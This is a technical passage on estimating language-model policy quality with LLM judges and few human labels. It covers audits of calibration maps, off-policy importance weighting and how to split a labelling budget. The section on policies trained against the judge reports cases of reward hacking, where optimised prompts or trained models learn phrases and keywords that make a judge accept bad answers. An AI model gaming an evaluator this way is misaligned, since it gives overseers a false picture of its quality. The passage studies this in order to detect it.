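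The actual map did hardly better than this. The judge's J on these problems was only 0.05, and a map from such a weak judge gives every policy roughly the base policy's value, so a policy passes only if its true value is close to the base policy's. GPT-4o-mini may well favour its own programs, but that isn't needed to explain the result.

The three Arena policies that passed also seem to have had values close to the base policy's. So neither experiment shows that a map can correctly measure a large difference between policies, which is the case where an evaluator would most need it.

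### What a passed audit shows

A test that finds no bias may simply have had too few labels. For policy A, the difference between the label and the judge's verdict has a standard deviation of 0.42. With that spread and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the smallest bias that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 × 0.42/√m:

| Labels in the audit | Smallest bias detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
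| 50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.06 |
| 3,500 | 0.02 |

The recommended 50 to 200 labels can therefore miss biases much larger than the differences between most competing policies. In the Arena experiment, GPT-5's graded labels left residuals with about half this spread, so 50 labels would be enough to detect a bias of about 0.08 there, and 200 labels a bias of about 0.04.

Policy A's calibration map underestimates policy B's value by 0.068, enough to reverse the ranking. An audit with 100 labels would detect this bias only about 46% of the time, or about 26% if the evaluator corrected for testing four policies. Otherwise, B would pass the audit and the evaluator would report the wrong ranking.

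The audit labels are more useful as part of the estimate. Adding their mean residual to the map's average prediction gives an unbiased estimate of B's value, whether or not the map transports. This is PPI with A's map as the judge. With 100 labels, the interval would be about ±0.072, compared with ±0.094 from the labels alone. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer a new map, because adding a constant fixes only the mean. The correction is sufficient for an evaluator who wants only the policy value.

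Audits also cost more than you would expect from the headline savings. Landesberg and Narayan put the overhead of audits at 10–20%. In their main example, 250 labels served five policies, and auditing the other four with 50 to 200 labels each would take another 200 to 800 labels. At GPT-5's prices, those audits would add roughly 11–43% to the total cost. With human experts, labels would make up nearly the whole bill, so the audits would add 80–320%.

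### Testing for a small bias

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable bias, and assumes that the bias is at least that large until the data show otherwise. In the usual version, the map passes at the 5% level only if the whole 90% interval for the mean residual lies within the margin. Regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug behaves enough like the original.

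Suppose the margin is 0.05 and 100 audit labels give a mean residual of 0.02. The ordinary audit passes because the standard error is 0.042, so the residual is far from significant. The equivalence test fails because the 90% interval, from −0.05 to 0.09, extends past the margin. With so few labels, it would fail even if the mean residual were zero, because the interval would still extend 0.069 to either side.

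If the true bias is zero and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.42, an 80% chance of passing requires:

| Margin | Labels |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 600 |
| 0.03 | 1,700 |
| 0.02 | 3,800 |

The margin must be smaller than the difference the evaluator cares about. To trust the order of A and B, the margin would have to be below 0.04, which takes more than 900 labels from B. With that many labels, the evaluator could estimate B's value to within about ±0.03 without using A's map. An equivalence test for a single policy therefore rarely saves labels. It makes more sense for a correction that an organisation will reuse many times on similar policies, although each later policy could still be different.

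The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. A map might overrate medical answers and underrate legal ones by the same amount, which would matter if the mix of questions changed. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean residual within each tenth of the judge's scores, or within groups of users. Each group has only a fraction of the audit's labels, so the audit can miss larger biases within a group than it would overall.

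### Policies trained against the judge

Developers often use a judge's scores to improve a policy and then use the same judge to measure the improvement. A correction fitted before the policy was improved is especially unreliable in this case.

Using the judge to choose between responses has a limited effect on a map's accuracy. In the example with second tries, the policy still wrote the same kinds of response, and A's map remained correct. If the prompts had varied in difficulty, the map's estimate would have been somewhat too high, because second tries would come mostly from the hard prompts. Training the policy or rewriting its prompt, however, can produce new kinds of response. Suppose policy A learns to add a phrase that makes the judge accept most bad responses, so that specificity falls from 0.70 to 0.20 while the true value stays at 0.60. The acceptance rate rises from 0.66 to 0.86.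 The old map then gives 0.73 and Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives 0.93, so both show an improvement that didn't happen.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case like this. An automatic optimiser rewrote a policy's prompt to raise a judge's score for the policy's explanations. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser produced a prompt that made every explanation start with a standard preamble full of them. This raised the score without improving the explanations.

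The developers' judge had a similar problem. They tuned its prompt on 15 directories of code until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed 51.9% of the time. Error rates measured on the 15 directories would have been far too low, even for a policy that nobody had optimised.

Training the policy's weights can have the same effect as rewriting its prompt. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models against a judge that had no reference answers, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of answers the judge passed rose while the models' accuracy stayed flat, so the whole apparent gain was bias.

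The errors in Zhou's experiment also transferred to judges from other model families, so a second judge would have confirmed some of the false improvement. A stronger judge may help by slowing exploitation, but an old correction will still become wrong eventually. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports that, within a model family, policies exploited weaker judges faster. Another 2026 experiment, which the paper cites, found the same after weakening a judge that was already less capable than the policy.

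Labels collected before the training can't reveal any of this, because the responses that exploit the judge didn't exist yet. The evaluator has to label a random sample from the finished policy. If training continues, the next version needs its own labels.

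## Estimating a policy from another policy's logged responses

The methods so far all use responses from the policy under evaluation, but sometimes an evaluator can't get any. For example, a hospital can't let an untested system choose treatments just to see how patients do. The evaluator may still have a log of another policy's responses, with labels or judge scores. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's value from such a log. The policy that produced the log is called the logger.

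For ordinary text this is rarely necessary because, as Landesberg and Narayan point out, a language model's responses are cheap to generate.

### Importance weights

Suppose a support assistant can either answer a request itself or hand it to a person. For simplicity, all requests are alike.

| | Answer | Hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Logger's probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| New policy's probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
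| Importance weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Share of good outcomes | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The logger's value is 0.55 and the new policy's is 0.65. The importance weight w is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logger's. The new policy hands over three times as often as the logger, so each logged hand-over has a weight of 3.

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) averages the weighted labels:

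θ̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ

Suppose a log of 100 requests contains 80 answers, 40 of them good, and 20 hand-overs, 15 of them good. With a weight of 0.5 on answers and 3 on hand-overs, the estimate is (0.5 × 40 + 3 × 15)/100 = 0.65. The estimate is unbiased because the logger's probability cancels in the expected value, provided that the probabilities are correct and the logger has some chance of taking each action the new policy can take.

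Rare actions increase the variance of IPS because their weights are huge. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) notes that this variance has no upper limit when logged probabilities can be close to zero, and reduces it by clipping, which caps the weights. But clipping adds bias. With a cap of 2, the expected estimate in the example would be 0.50, below even the logger's value.

### Self-normalising and effective sample size

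IPS is also sensitive to how often each action happens to occur. Suppose the log has 24 hand-overs instead of 20, with the same success rates as before. IPS then gives 0.73. The weights add up to 110 instead of 100, and self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) divides by that total:

θ̂ = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This gives 73/110 = 0.66. With 100 requests, the standard error is about 0.064 for SNIPS and 0.101 for IPS. SNIPS has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found in simulations that self-normalising could reduce the error when some weights were very large, but made little difference or slightly increased it in other settings.

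The effective sample size (ESS) measures how unevenly the weights are spread:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the original log, the effective sample size (ESS) is 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 logged requests are worth roughly 50 labelled requests from the new policy. The ESS ignores the labels; taking them into account gives about 55. When the weights average 1, the ESS as a share of the log is 1 divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is 2, so the share is 50%. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen's advice to reject an estimate if this share is below 1%.

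A high ESS doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose the logger never hands over. Every logged request is then an answer with a weight of 0.4, so the weights are equal and the ESS is 100 out of 100. SNIPS gives 0.50 when the true value is 0.65, because the log contains no data on hand-overs. The problem is visible in the mean weight, which is 0.4 when it should be 1, but SNIPS divides by the mean weight, so its estimate doesn't show the discrepancy.

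This becomes worse when developers use SNIPS to choose a policy. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that moving probability to actions outside the log can raise a recommender's estimated value, because it shrinks the SNIPS denominator.

### The doubly robust estimator

An evaluator may also have a model f that predicts the label from the request and the action, such as a calibrated judge. The doubly robust estimator averages the model's predictions for the new policy and adds a weighted correction from the log:

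θ̂ = (average prediction under the new policy) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)

This is PPI with an importance weight on each residual. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 for answers and 0.70 for hand-overs. The average prediction for the new policy is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.66. The mean residual is −0.10 for answers and +0.05 for hand-overs, so the correction is 0.80 × 0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.20 × 3 × 0.05 = −0.01, and the estimate is 0.65. Without the weights, the correction would be −0.07 and the estimate 0.59.

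A doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. If the model is right, its residuals average zero for each action, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The weighted residuals correct a wrong model's errors on average if the weights are right. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small. Suppose the evaluator wrongly believes that the logger hands over 30% of requests. IPS then gives 0.53 on average, but the doubly robust estimate is 0.634.

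In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) applied the doubly robust method to evaluating policies from logged decisions, a task that they say arises in health care and internet advertising. In their experiments, it estimated policy values more accurately than a model or weights alone.

### Why long responses defeat the method

A language model's response is a long series of token choices. The response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences accumulate.

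Suppose the logger chooses between two equally likely tokens at each step, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the mean squared ratio is 1.01. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a response is 1.01 raised to the number of tokens:

| Tokens | Mean squared weight | ESS as a share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 99% |
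| 100 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 500 | 145 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.005% |

For 500-token responses, a log of 10,000 responses is about as informative as 69 responses from the new policy. Half of the logged responses have a weight below about 0.08, and the top 1% have nearly half of the total weight.

Training a language model on responses from an older version of it has the same problem. *VESPO* (2026) describes the weight's variance as growing exponentially with response length, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses the reinforcement learning term for this, the "curse of the horizon".

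Landesberg and Narayan simulated the effect with exact probabilities. For medium and large differences between the policies, the typical error of IPS rose from about 0.02 for 25-token responses to about 0.5 for 400-token responses. Averaging scores of fresh responses from the new policy kept the error near 0.01 at every length. The simulated outcome depended only on the first token. An evaluator who knew this could have avoided the problem by using the first token's ratio as the weight, but nobody knows which tokens matter in real text.

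### The Arena results

In their Arena experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used the base policy's responses as the log and tried to estimate from it how good the other policies were. They computed the weights by teacher forcing, which means giving a model an existing response and reading the probability it assigns to each token. Some of the raw weights were as small as 10⁻¹³⁰.

They then stabilised the weights. They fitted a rising and a falling function of the judge's score to the weights, and mixed these with a constant weight of 1 so as to minimise the variance. This greatly increased the ESS:

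| Policy | Raw ESS | After stabilising |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the logger | 26% | 99% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% |

Yet the stabilised estimates, which also used calibrated judge scores, put only 47% of policy pairs in the right order, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. SNIPS with raw weights ordered 38% of pairs correctly, while calibrated judge scores on fresh responses ordered 92–94% correctly.

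When the weights are nearly even, every policy gets almost the same estimate as the logger, so the estimates can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. If the weights average 1, the weighted mean of the scores differs from their plain mean by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the scores. An ESS of 85% implies a standard deviation of 0.43 for the weights. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of about 0.75, roughly the logger's value, have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. The estimate for the unhelpful policy therefore couldn't fall below about 0.56, but its true value was 0.48 or lower.

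The typical error, which excludes the unhelpful policy, doesn't show this problem. It was 0.025 with stabilised weights, almost as low as the 0.022 for fresh responses, because the remaining policies' values were close to the logger's.

Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, even out weights during training in a simpler way that makes the side effect easy to see. They raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, and show that the results are exact weights for a policy between the logging policy and the target policy. In the support example, taking square roots raises the ESS from 50% to 83%, but the estimate becomes 0.595, the value of a policy that hands over 38% of requests instead of 60%.

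The doubly robust estimator didn't outperform fresh responses alone either. With raw weights, it ordered 78% of pairs correctly. With stabilised weights and response length as an input, it reached 94.1%, compared with 94.4% without the log, so the log added noise and almost no useful information.

### Unreliable token probabilities

The clone used the same model and prompt as the logger, so all its weights should have been 1 and its raw ESS 100%. The ESS was actually 26%, so the probabilities were wrong. Landesberg and Narayan suspect differences in how text was split into tokens, small rounding errors and inconsistent results from the model provider. Small errors in each token's probability are enough to cause this drop. If the errors in the logarithm of each token's ratio were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.067, the ESS for 300-token responses would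 fall to about 26%.

Many evaluators can't compute these weights. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't support teacher forcing for their chat models, and they found only one hosting service for open-weight models that supported it reliably.

### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a lower limit on the standard error. Take a set T of responses that are typical of the new policy. Let α be the share of the new policy's responses in T, β the share of the logger's, and σ the smallest standard deviation of the label for any single response in T. Then

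SE ≥ (σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²)

The coverage factor, α/√β, is large when the logger rarely produces responses like the new policy's. The mismatch factor, √(1 + χ²), is large when the logger produces responses in T but in very different proportions from the new policy. The term 1 + χ² is the mean squared weight within T, after rescaling the weights there to average 1.

If T consists of the hand-overs in the support example, α is 0.60 and β is 0.20, so the coverage factor is 1.34. The mismatch factor is 1 because T contains only one action. With σ = 0.43 and 100 requests, the standard error must be at least 0.058. SNIPS has a standard error of 0.064, slightly above this bound.

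For the Arena policies, the researchers defined T so that α was 0.90, and measured β. They also report an overall factor for each policy. If that is the product of the two factors in the bound, dividing it by the coverage factor gives the mismatch:

| Policy | β | Overall factor | Coverage | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 80% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Different system prompt | 49% | 60.5 | 1.3 | 47 |
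| Larger model | 19% | 23.8 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Unhelpful | 26% | 37.6 | 1.8 | 21 |

The researchers attribute the failure mainly to the logger rarely producing responses typical of the other policies. By this arithmetic, poor coverage at most doubles the standard error, and mismatch accounts for most of the remaining increase. Of the three policies that differ from the logger, the one with a different system prompt has the best coverage, but its standard error increases by the largest factor overall.

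The paper advises against relying on logged data when β is below 70%. At 70%, the coverage factor is only 1.08, so we learn little about the mismatch from passing this check. The measurements are also uncertain because they depend on token probabilities. For a true clone, β should be 90% and the mismatch factor should be 1.

The bound applies to the true weights. Stabilised weights can give a smaller standard error, but only by adding bias. The bound also drops to zero if rescoring a response always gives the same score, as with unit tests or a fully consistent judge. The variance of the weights can still make the estimate too noisy to use then, but this bound doesn't reflect that.

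### Weighting by meaning

Sometimes the evaluator can run the new policy but has labels only for an older policy's responses. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) handles this case without token probabilities. It converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then weights the labelled responses so that, as a group, they resemble the new policy's responses as closely as possible. The estimate is the judge's average score on the new responses plus the weighted mean residual on the old ones.

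They tested this on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with a panel of small models as the judge and the win rate against a group of other models as the value. The mean absolute errors were:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting alone | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| PPI++ | 0.301 | 0.196 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| PPI | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |

Token probabilities weren't available, so the researchers used a classifier to estimate the importance weights. PPI++ probably did badly because a low λ pulls its estimate toward the older policies' mean label.

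The improvement was less clear on RewardBench 2, another set of human preferences. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OTROPE's error was 0.103, compared with 0.125 for the doubly robust estimator, but OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 0.077 across runs. Errors of 5 to 10 points are also too large to separate closely matched policies.

The method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings, and that some of the old responses resemble the new ones. A policy trained to exploit the judge could violate both assumptions.

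### Where logged data are still useful

Importance weighting can work well when the action is a single choice from a short list, such as which tool to call or which article to recommend. If two policies differ only in how they make that choice, the other probability ratios cancel and the weight depends only on the choice. The logging policy must choose partly at random and record its probabilities, so developers have to plan this before they collect the log.

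For long text, the policies have to be nearly identical. In the example with two tokens, probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475 instead of 0.5 would leave an ESS of about 29% after 500 tokens.

Testing a bad treatment policy could kill people, so medicine has strong reasons to use logs instead. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a language-model policy that chooses a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. They restricted the model to 25 combinations, so they could calculate the exact probability of each. Using records of patients held out from training, they estimated that the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' on the study's reward scale, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300.

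Even with 25 actions, the weights multiply over a patient's stay. In a three-day stay with 18 decisions, a mean squared ratio of 1.3 per decision would reduce the ESS to 0.9%. Pei and colleagues warn that the weights can become concentrated on a few patients. They use a doubly robust estimate with clipped weights, so the result depends heavily on their model of patient outcomes. A second method gave a consistent result, but it also relies on a learned model. Their policy chooses among treatments proposed by a model trained to imitate clinicians. It needed less clipping than a policy that picked the treatment with the highest predicted value.

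When real trials are possible but slow, a simulator can take the judge's place. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran robot policies in many simulated settings and repeated a random selection of them with a real robot. They used PPI to correct the simulator's average error, which reduced the number of real trials needed for similar confidence bounds by 20–25%. In one example, the simulator was too inaccurate to improve on real trials alone.

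For language-model agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning the simulator from the log and running the new policy in it, so the evaluator needs no importance weights. But the simulator may be wrong about situations that the logging policy never reached. Measuring its average error for the new policy, as the robotics researchers did, requires running that policy in the real environment.

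## How many labels a judge can replace, and where to spend them

How many labels a judge can save depends mainly on the correlation ρ between its scores and the labels. In the robotics experiment, the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%.

### The ceiling on savings

With the best weight on the judge, the estimate's variance is the label mean's variance times 1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n). As the judged set grows, m/n approaches zero and the variance falls towards

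Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/m

With unlimited judge scores, m labels give the same variance as m/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge, so a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). For policy A, ρ² is 0.385 and this limit is 1.63, so 400 labels can be equivalent to at most 650. The 10,000 judge scores in the example already make them equivalent to about 635, so another million scores would add the equivalent of only 15 labels.

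The judge's scores explain a share ρ² of the variance in the labels, and only labels can average out the rest. The judge can therefore save at most a share ρ² of the labels. The evaluator of policy A needs at least 246 labels with a judge to match the precision of 400 labels without one.

| Correlation ρ | Labels saved, at most | Multiplier, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 1.3 |
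| 0.62 (policy A) | 38.5% | 1.6 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that with 0/1 labels and scores, no unbiased method can do better than this from a random labelled set, whatever the sample size.

How often a judge agrees with the labeller is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. Suppose a policy has a true value of 0.90 and a judge accepts 90% of its responses at random. This judge has no bias and agrees with the labeller 82% of the time, like policy A's judge. But its correlation with the labels is zero, so it doesn't save any labels.

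Youden's J is more useful because ρ² lies between 4θ(1 − θ)J² and |J|. For policy A, these bounds put the multiplier between 1.5 and 2.5. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the true multiplier was usually much closer to the lower bound.

### When the judge is no better than the policy

The main theorem in the same paper concerns judges whose agreement rate r is at least one half but no higher than the policy's true value θ. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the worth of the labels. The reasoning, simplified from the proof for graded scores, has four steps:

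1. Take all the responses with the same verdict and guess the more common label for each. If these guesses are right a share a of the time, the variance of the labels in this group is a(1 − a). Since a is at least one half, this is at least (1 − a)/2.
2. Averaged over both verdicts, the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is at least half the error rate of these guesses.
3. Following the judge makes the guesses right a share r of the time, and always guessing "good" makes them right a share θ of the time. Any other rule is right at most half the time. Since r is no higher than θ, the error rate is at least 1 − θ.
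4. The unexplained variance is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2. The labels' total variance is θ(1 − θ), so the unexplained share is at least 1/(2θ).

The multiplier is thus at most 2θ, or 1.8 for a policy with a true value of 0.90. A judge reaches this limit if its agreement rate equals θ and it never accepts a bad response.

The judge saves almost no labels if the policy correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others. The multiplier is then at most 1.125. If the judge gets 80% of yes/no questions right and the policy gets 85% right, it is only 1.01.

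The theorem doesn't apply to policy A, because its judge agrees with the labeller more often (82%) than A gives a good response (60%). The same reasoning still limits the multiplier to 2.7, and the actual value is 1.63. So even a judge whose agreement rate is well above the policy's rate of good responses may not double the effective number of labels.

The factor of two assumes that the labels are 0 or 1, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the method doesn't model how labels and scores vary from prompt to prompt. Comparing r with θ makes most sense when judging is about as hard as doing the task. If checking an answer is much easier than finding it, a judge can be more reliable than a policy that is better at the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could multiply the effective number of labels by up to four.

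Using graded scores is not enough to avoid the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar result for PPI++ with scores between 0 and 1, using a version of the agreement rate that accounts for the judge's confidence.

### Savings with real judges

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation for 2024 models on MMLU. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B judged six models by comparing the models' answers with their own. The multiplier stayed below two, and often well below, except when the strongest judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts with expert preferences, GPT-4's multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it.

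Using the probability Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, instead of a 0/1 verdict, consistently saved more labels. The multiplier was still below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

Older metrics saved fewer labels. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang found in 2018 that metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a text's wording with a reference text, improved data efficiency by only about 10%, according to Dorner and colleagues.

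Newer judges have not clearly done better. The limit based on J puts the multiplier at no more than 1.9 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 on the human votes about Claude Opus 4, and at no more than about 1.1 for any of the judges that Lyu and Thompson compared with workers' ratings.

Lee and colleagues derived a condition for Rogan–Gladen, a correlation above 0.71, which is the same as a multiplier above two. Their judges did not meet it on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, so savings this large are possible with human preferences. An evaluator shouldn't count on them without a pilot sample.

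### Dividing a budget between labels and judge scores

So far, judge scores have been free. Landesberg and Narayan derive the best split when they aren't. Suppose a judge score costs c_S, a label costs c_Y, and the estimate's variance is

σ_e²/n + σ_c²/m

Here σ_e²/n is the error from the sample of judge scores and σ_c²/m is the error from the correction. One more dollar of judge scores reduces the variance by about σ_e²/(c_S n²), and one more dollar of labels reduces it by about σ_c²/(c_Y m²). At the best split the two are equal, because otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving money from one to the other. This gives the square-root rule:

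m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) × σ_c/σ_e

For policy A with unweighted PPI, σ_e² is the variance of the judge's scores, 0.224, and σ_c² is the variance of the residuals, 0.176. If a label costs 16 times as much as a judge score, m/n = 0.25 × 0.89 = 0.22, or 22 labels per 100 judged items.

However, the rule finds the best split only among those that use the judge. At this price, unweighted PPI has 21% more variance than the estimate from spending the whole budget on labels.

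Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, avoid some of that loss by including the labelled items in the judge's average. Chance errors in the average and the correction then partly cancel, so extra judge scores matter less and the best split shifts to 43 labels per 100 scores. If the judge is too inaccurate, their formula recommends labelling every item. PPI++ with the best weight does better still. The table shows the best split for each method when the budget would pay for 400 labels:

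| Method | Labels | Judge scores | Labels per 100 scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 400 | 0 | – | ±0.048 |
| Unweighted PPI | 310 | 1,410 | 22 | ±0.053 |
| PPI, labelled items in the judge's average | 350 | 810 | 43 | ±0.048 |
| PPI++ at the best weight | 330 | 1,060 | 32 | ±0.045 |

At this price, even the best method gains little. In the original design, with 400 labels and 10,000 further judge scores, the judge scores would cost as much as 650 labels, including those for the labelled items, but be worth only 235. That design suits labels that cost about 1,000 times as much as a judge score, which is more realistic when a physician does the labelling than when a stronger model does.

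PPI++ beats labels alone only when ρ is above 2√κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the price of a judge score divided by the price of a label. The threshold is 0.47 when a label costs 16 times as much as a judge score, and 0.06 when it costs 1,000 times as much.

Landesberg and Narayan apply the square-root rule to their Arena experiment, where GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much as the judge. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, they attribute about 90% of the variance to the correction. From this they calculate that they should have labeled 17% of the prompts instead of 5%. By their figures, that would have reduced the variance by about a quarter for the same money.

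Their figures also imply that the judge explained 69% of the variance in GPT-5's labels. In the public sample from this experiment, the correlation was only 0.39, which is below the 0.47 threshold and means that the judge explained only 15% of the variance. If the sample is representative, an evaluator estimating the value of a single policy should have bought only GPT-5 labels, unless response length made the predictions much more accurate.

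An evaluator can check a budget split without calculating the best one, because at the best split the correction's share of the variance equals the labels' share of the money. In the Arena example, labels took about 44% of the money and the correction caused 90% of the variance, so the next dollar should have been spent on labels.

When P policies share one correction, they share the labels used to estimate it, but each policy still needs its own judge scores. The best ratio of labels to prompts therefore rises by a factor of √P, from 17% to 38% for five policies. This assumes that the correction is valid for all of them.

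### Stratified labelling

A judge is usually more reliable on some items than on others, and labels are most useful where it makes the most mistakes. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, divide the items into groups, called strata, before labelling. They estimate the mean in each stratum with PPI++ and combine the results:

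θ̂ = Σ_k w_k {Ȳ_k(labelled) + λ_k[S̄_k(judged) − S̄_k(labelled)]}

Here w_k is the share of the population in stratum k. Weighting by w_k keeps the estimate unbiased for fixed λ_k even if one stratum gets far more labels than its share. The best number of labels for a stratum is proportional to w_k times the standard deviation of Y − λ_k S within it.

Lee and colleagues' allocation rule for good and bad responses follows similar logic, but an evaluator can't apply it without knowing the labels. Strata based on the prompt or the judge's score are known in advance.

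Suppose half of policy A's prompts are factual questions, on which the judge is right 98% of the time, and half are requests for advice, on which it is right 66% of the time. Policy A gives a good response to 60% of each. The judge's overall error rates can then be exactly the same as before. With 400 labels and unlimited judge scores, the results are:

| Design | Factual labels | Advice labels | 95% interval | Worth in labels |
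|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strata | about 200 | about 200 | ±0.038 | 650 |
| Strata, equal labels | 200 | 200 | ±0.034 | 790 |
| Strata, best allocation | 91 | 309 | ±0.030 | 1,020 |

The last two rows exceed the earlier ceiling of 650 because they use prompt information that the ceiling leaves out. But the 91 factual labels would contain only about two judge errors on average, and in 16% of samples they would contain none. When that happens, the estimated variance in that stratum is zero, which makes the interval too narrow. Setting a minimum number of labels per stratum reduces this risk.

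In tests on real data, Fisch and colleagues divided the items into ten strata by the judge's score, because they expected the judge's accuracy to vary with the kind of prediction it made. They estimated each stratum's residual variance from the judge's confidence and used it to decide how many labels each stratum should get. A poorly calibrated judge makes this allocation less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate.

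The experiments used three datasets: summaries checked against their source document (Seahorse), answers checked against a supporting document (AttributedQA), and photographs of galaxies. At the points where stratification helped most, PPI++ narrowed the intervals by about 10%, 20% and 25% compared with labels alone, and stratified PPI++ narrowed them by about 20%, 30% and 35%. Using the judge's confidence to allocate labels among the strata made a large difference for the galaxies and a smaller one for the two text datasets.

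They also report that 300 Seahorse labels gave the precision of about 600. That requires an interval 29% narrower than the labels alone would give, which doesn't fit well with the 20% figure unless the two come from different sample sizes. An interval 20% narrower makes 300 labels equivalent to about 470.

Part of the gain comes from using the scores more flexibly. Ten strata based on the score can capture a curved relationship between scores and labels, while PPI++ fits only a straight line. With policy A's 0/1 judge, stratifying by verdict gives the group-means estimate from earlier and no further gain in large samples.

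Dorner and colleagues used MMLU's 57 subjects as strata. When GPT-4 judged Claude, the multiplier was higher within most subjects than overall but stayed below two in all of them. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded two in only six subjects.

### Labelling items where the judge is uncertain

Active labelling applies the same idea to single items, so the evaluator gives each item x its own probability π(x) of receiving a label. Angelopoulos and colleagues use an estimator from Zrnic and Candès, which is PPI with the inverse-probability weights described earlier, here 1/π(x).

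If the evaluator labels item x with probability π(x), the item's contribution to the variance is proportional to u(x)/π(x), where u(x) is the judge's expected squared error on it, and its expected labelling cost is proportional to π(x). The best π(x) is therefore proportional to √u(x), so an item with four times the expected squared error should be twice as likely to get a label. If the formula gives a probability above 1, the evaluator always labels the item. Angelopoulos and colleagues also choose the ratio of labels to judge scores based on their prices, whereas earlier methods fixed it in advance.

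In the example with factual and advice prompts, 400 labels for 10,400 items would mean labelling 1.5% of the factual responses and 6.2% of the advice, so their residuals get weights of about 67 and 16 respectively. This weighted design narrows the interval to ±0.036, from ±0.042 for unweighted PPI with uniform labelling. Without the weights, the advice responses would dominate the correction. The judge is too generous on these responses, so the expected estimate would be 0.56 instead of 0.60.

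The evaluator doesn't know u(x), so they often have to rely on the judge's stated confidence. If that confidence were backwards, so that the evaluator labelled 6.2% of the factual responses and 1.5% of the advice, the estimate would still be unbiased, but the interval would be ±0.065, wider than the ±0.048 from 400 random labels without a judge. Some judges are much more confident than accurate, so it is safer to give every item a reasonable minimum chance of being labelled.

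Angelopoulos and colleagues report the largest savings on tasks where items vary a lot in difficulty. In their simulations, where the judge's expected errors were known exactly, active labelling had no advantage over labels alone when the judge's errors were large compared with the variance of the labels. They note that in practice judges' uncertainty estimates are imperfect and the evaluator starts with little information about the judge's errors.

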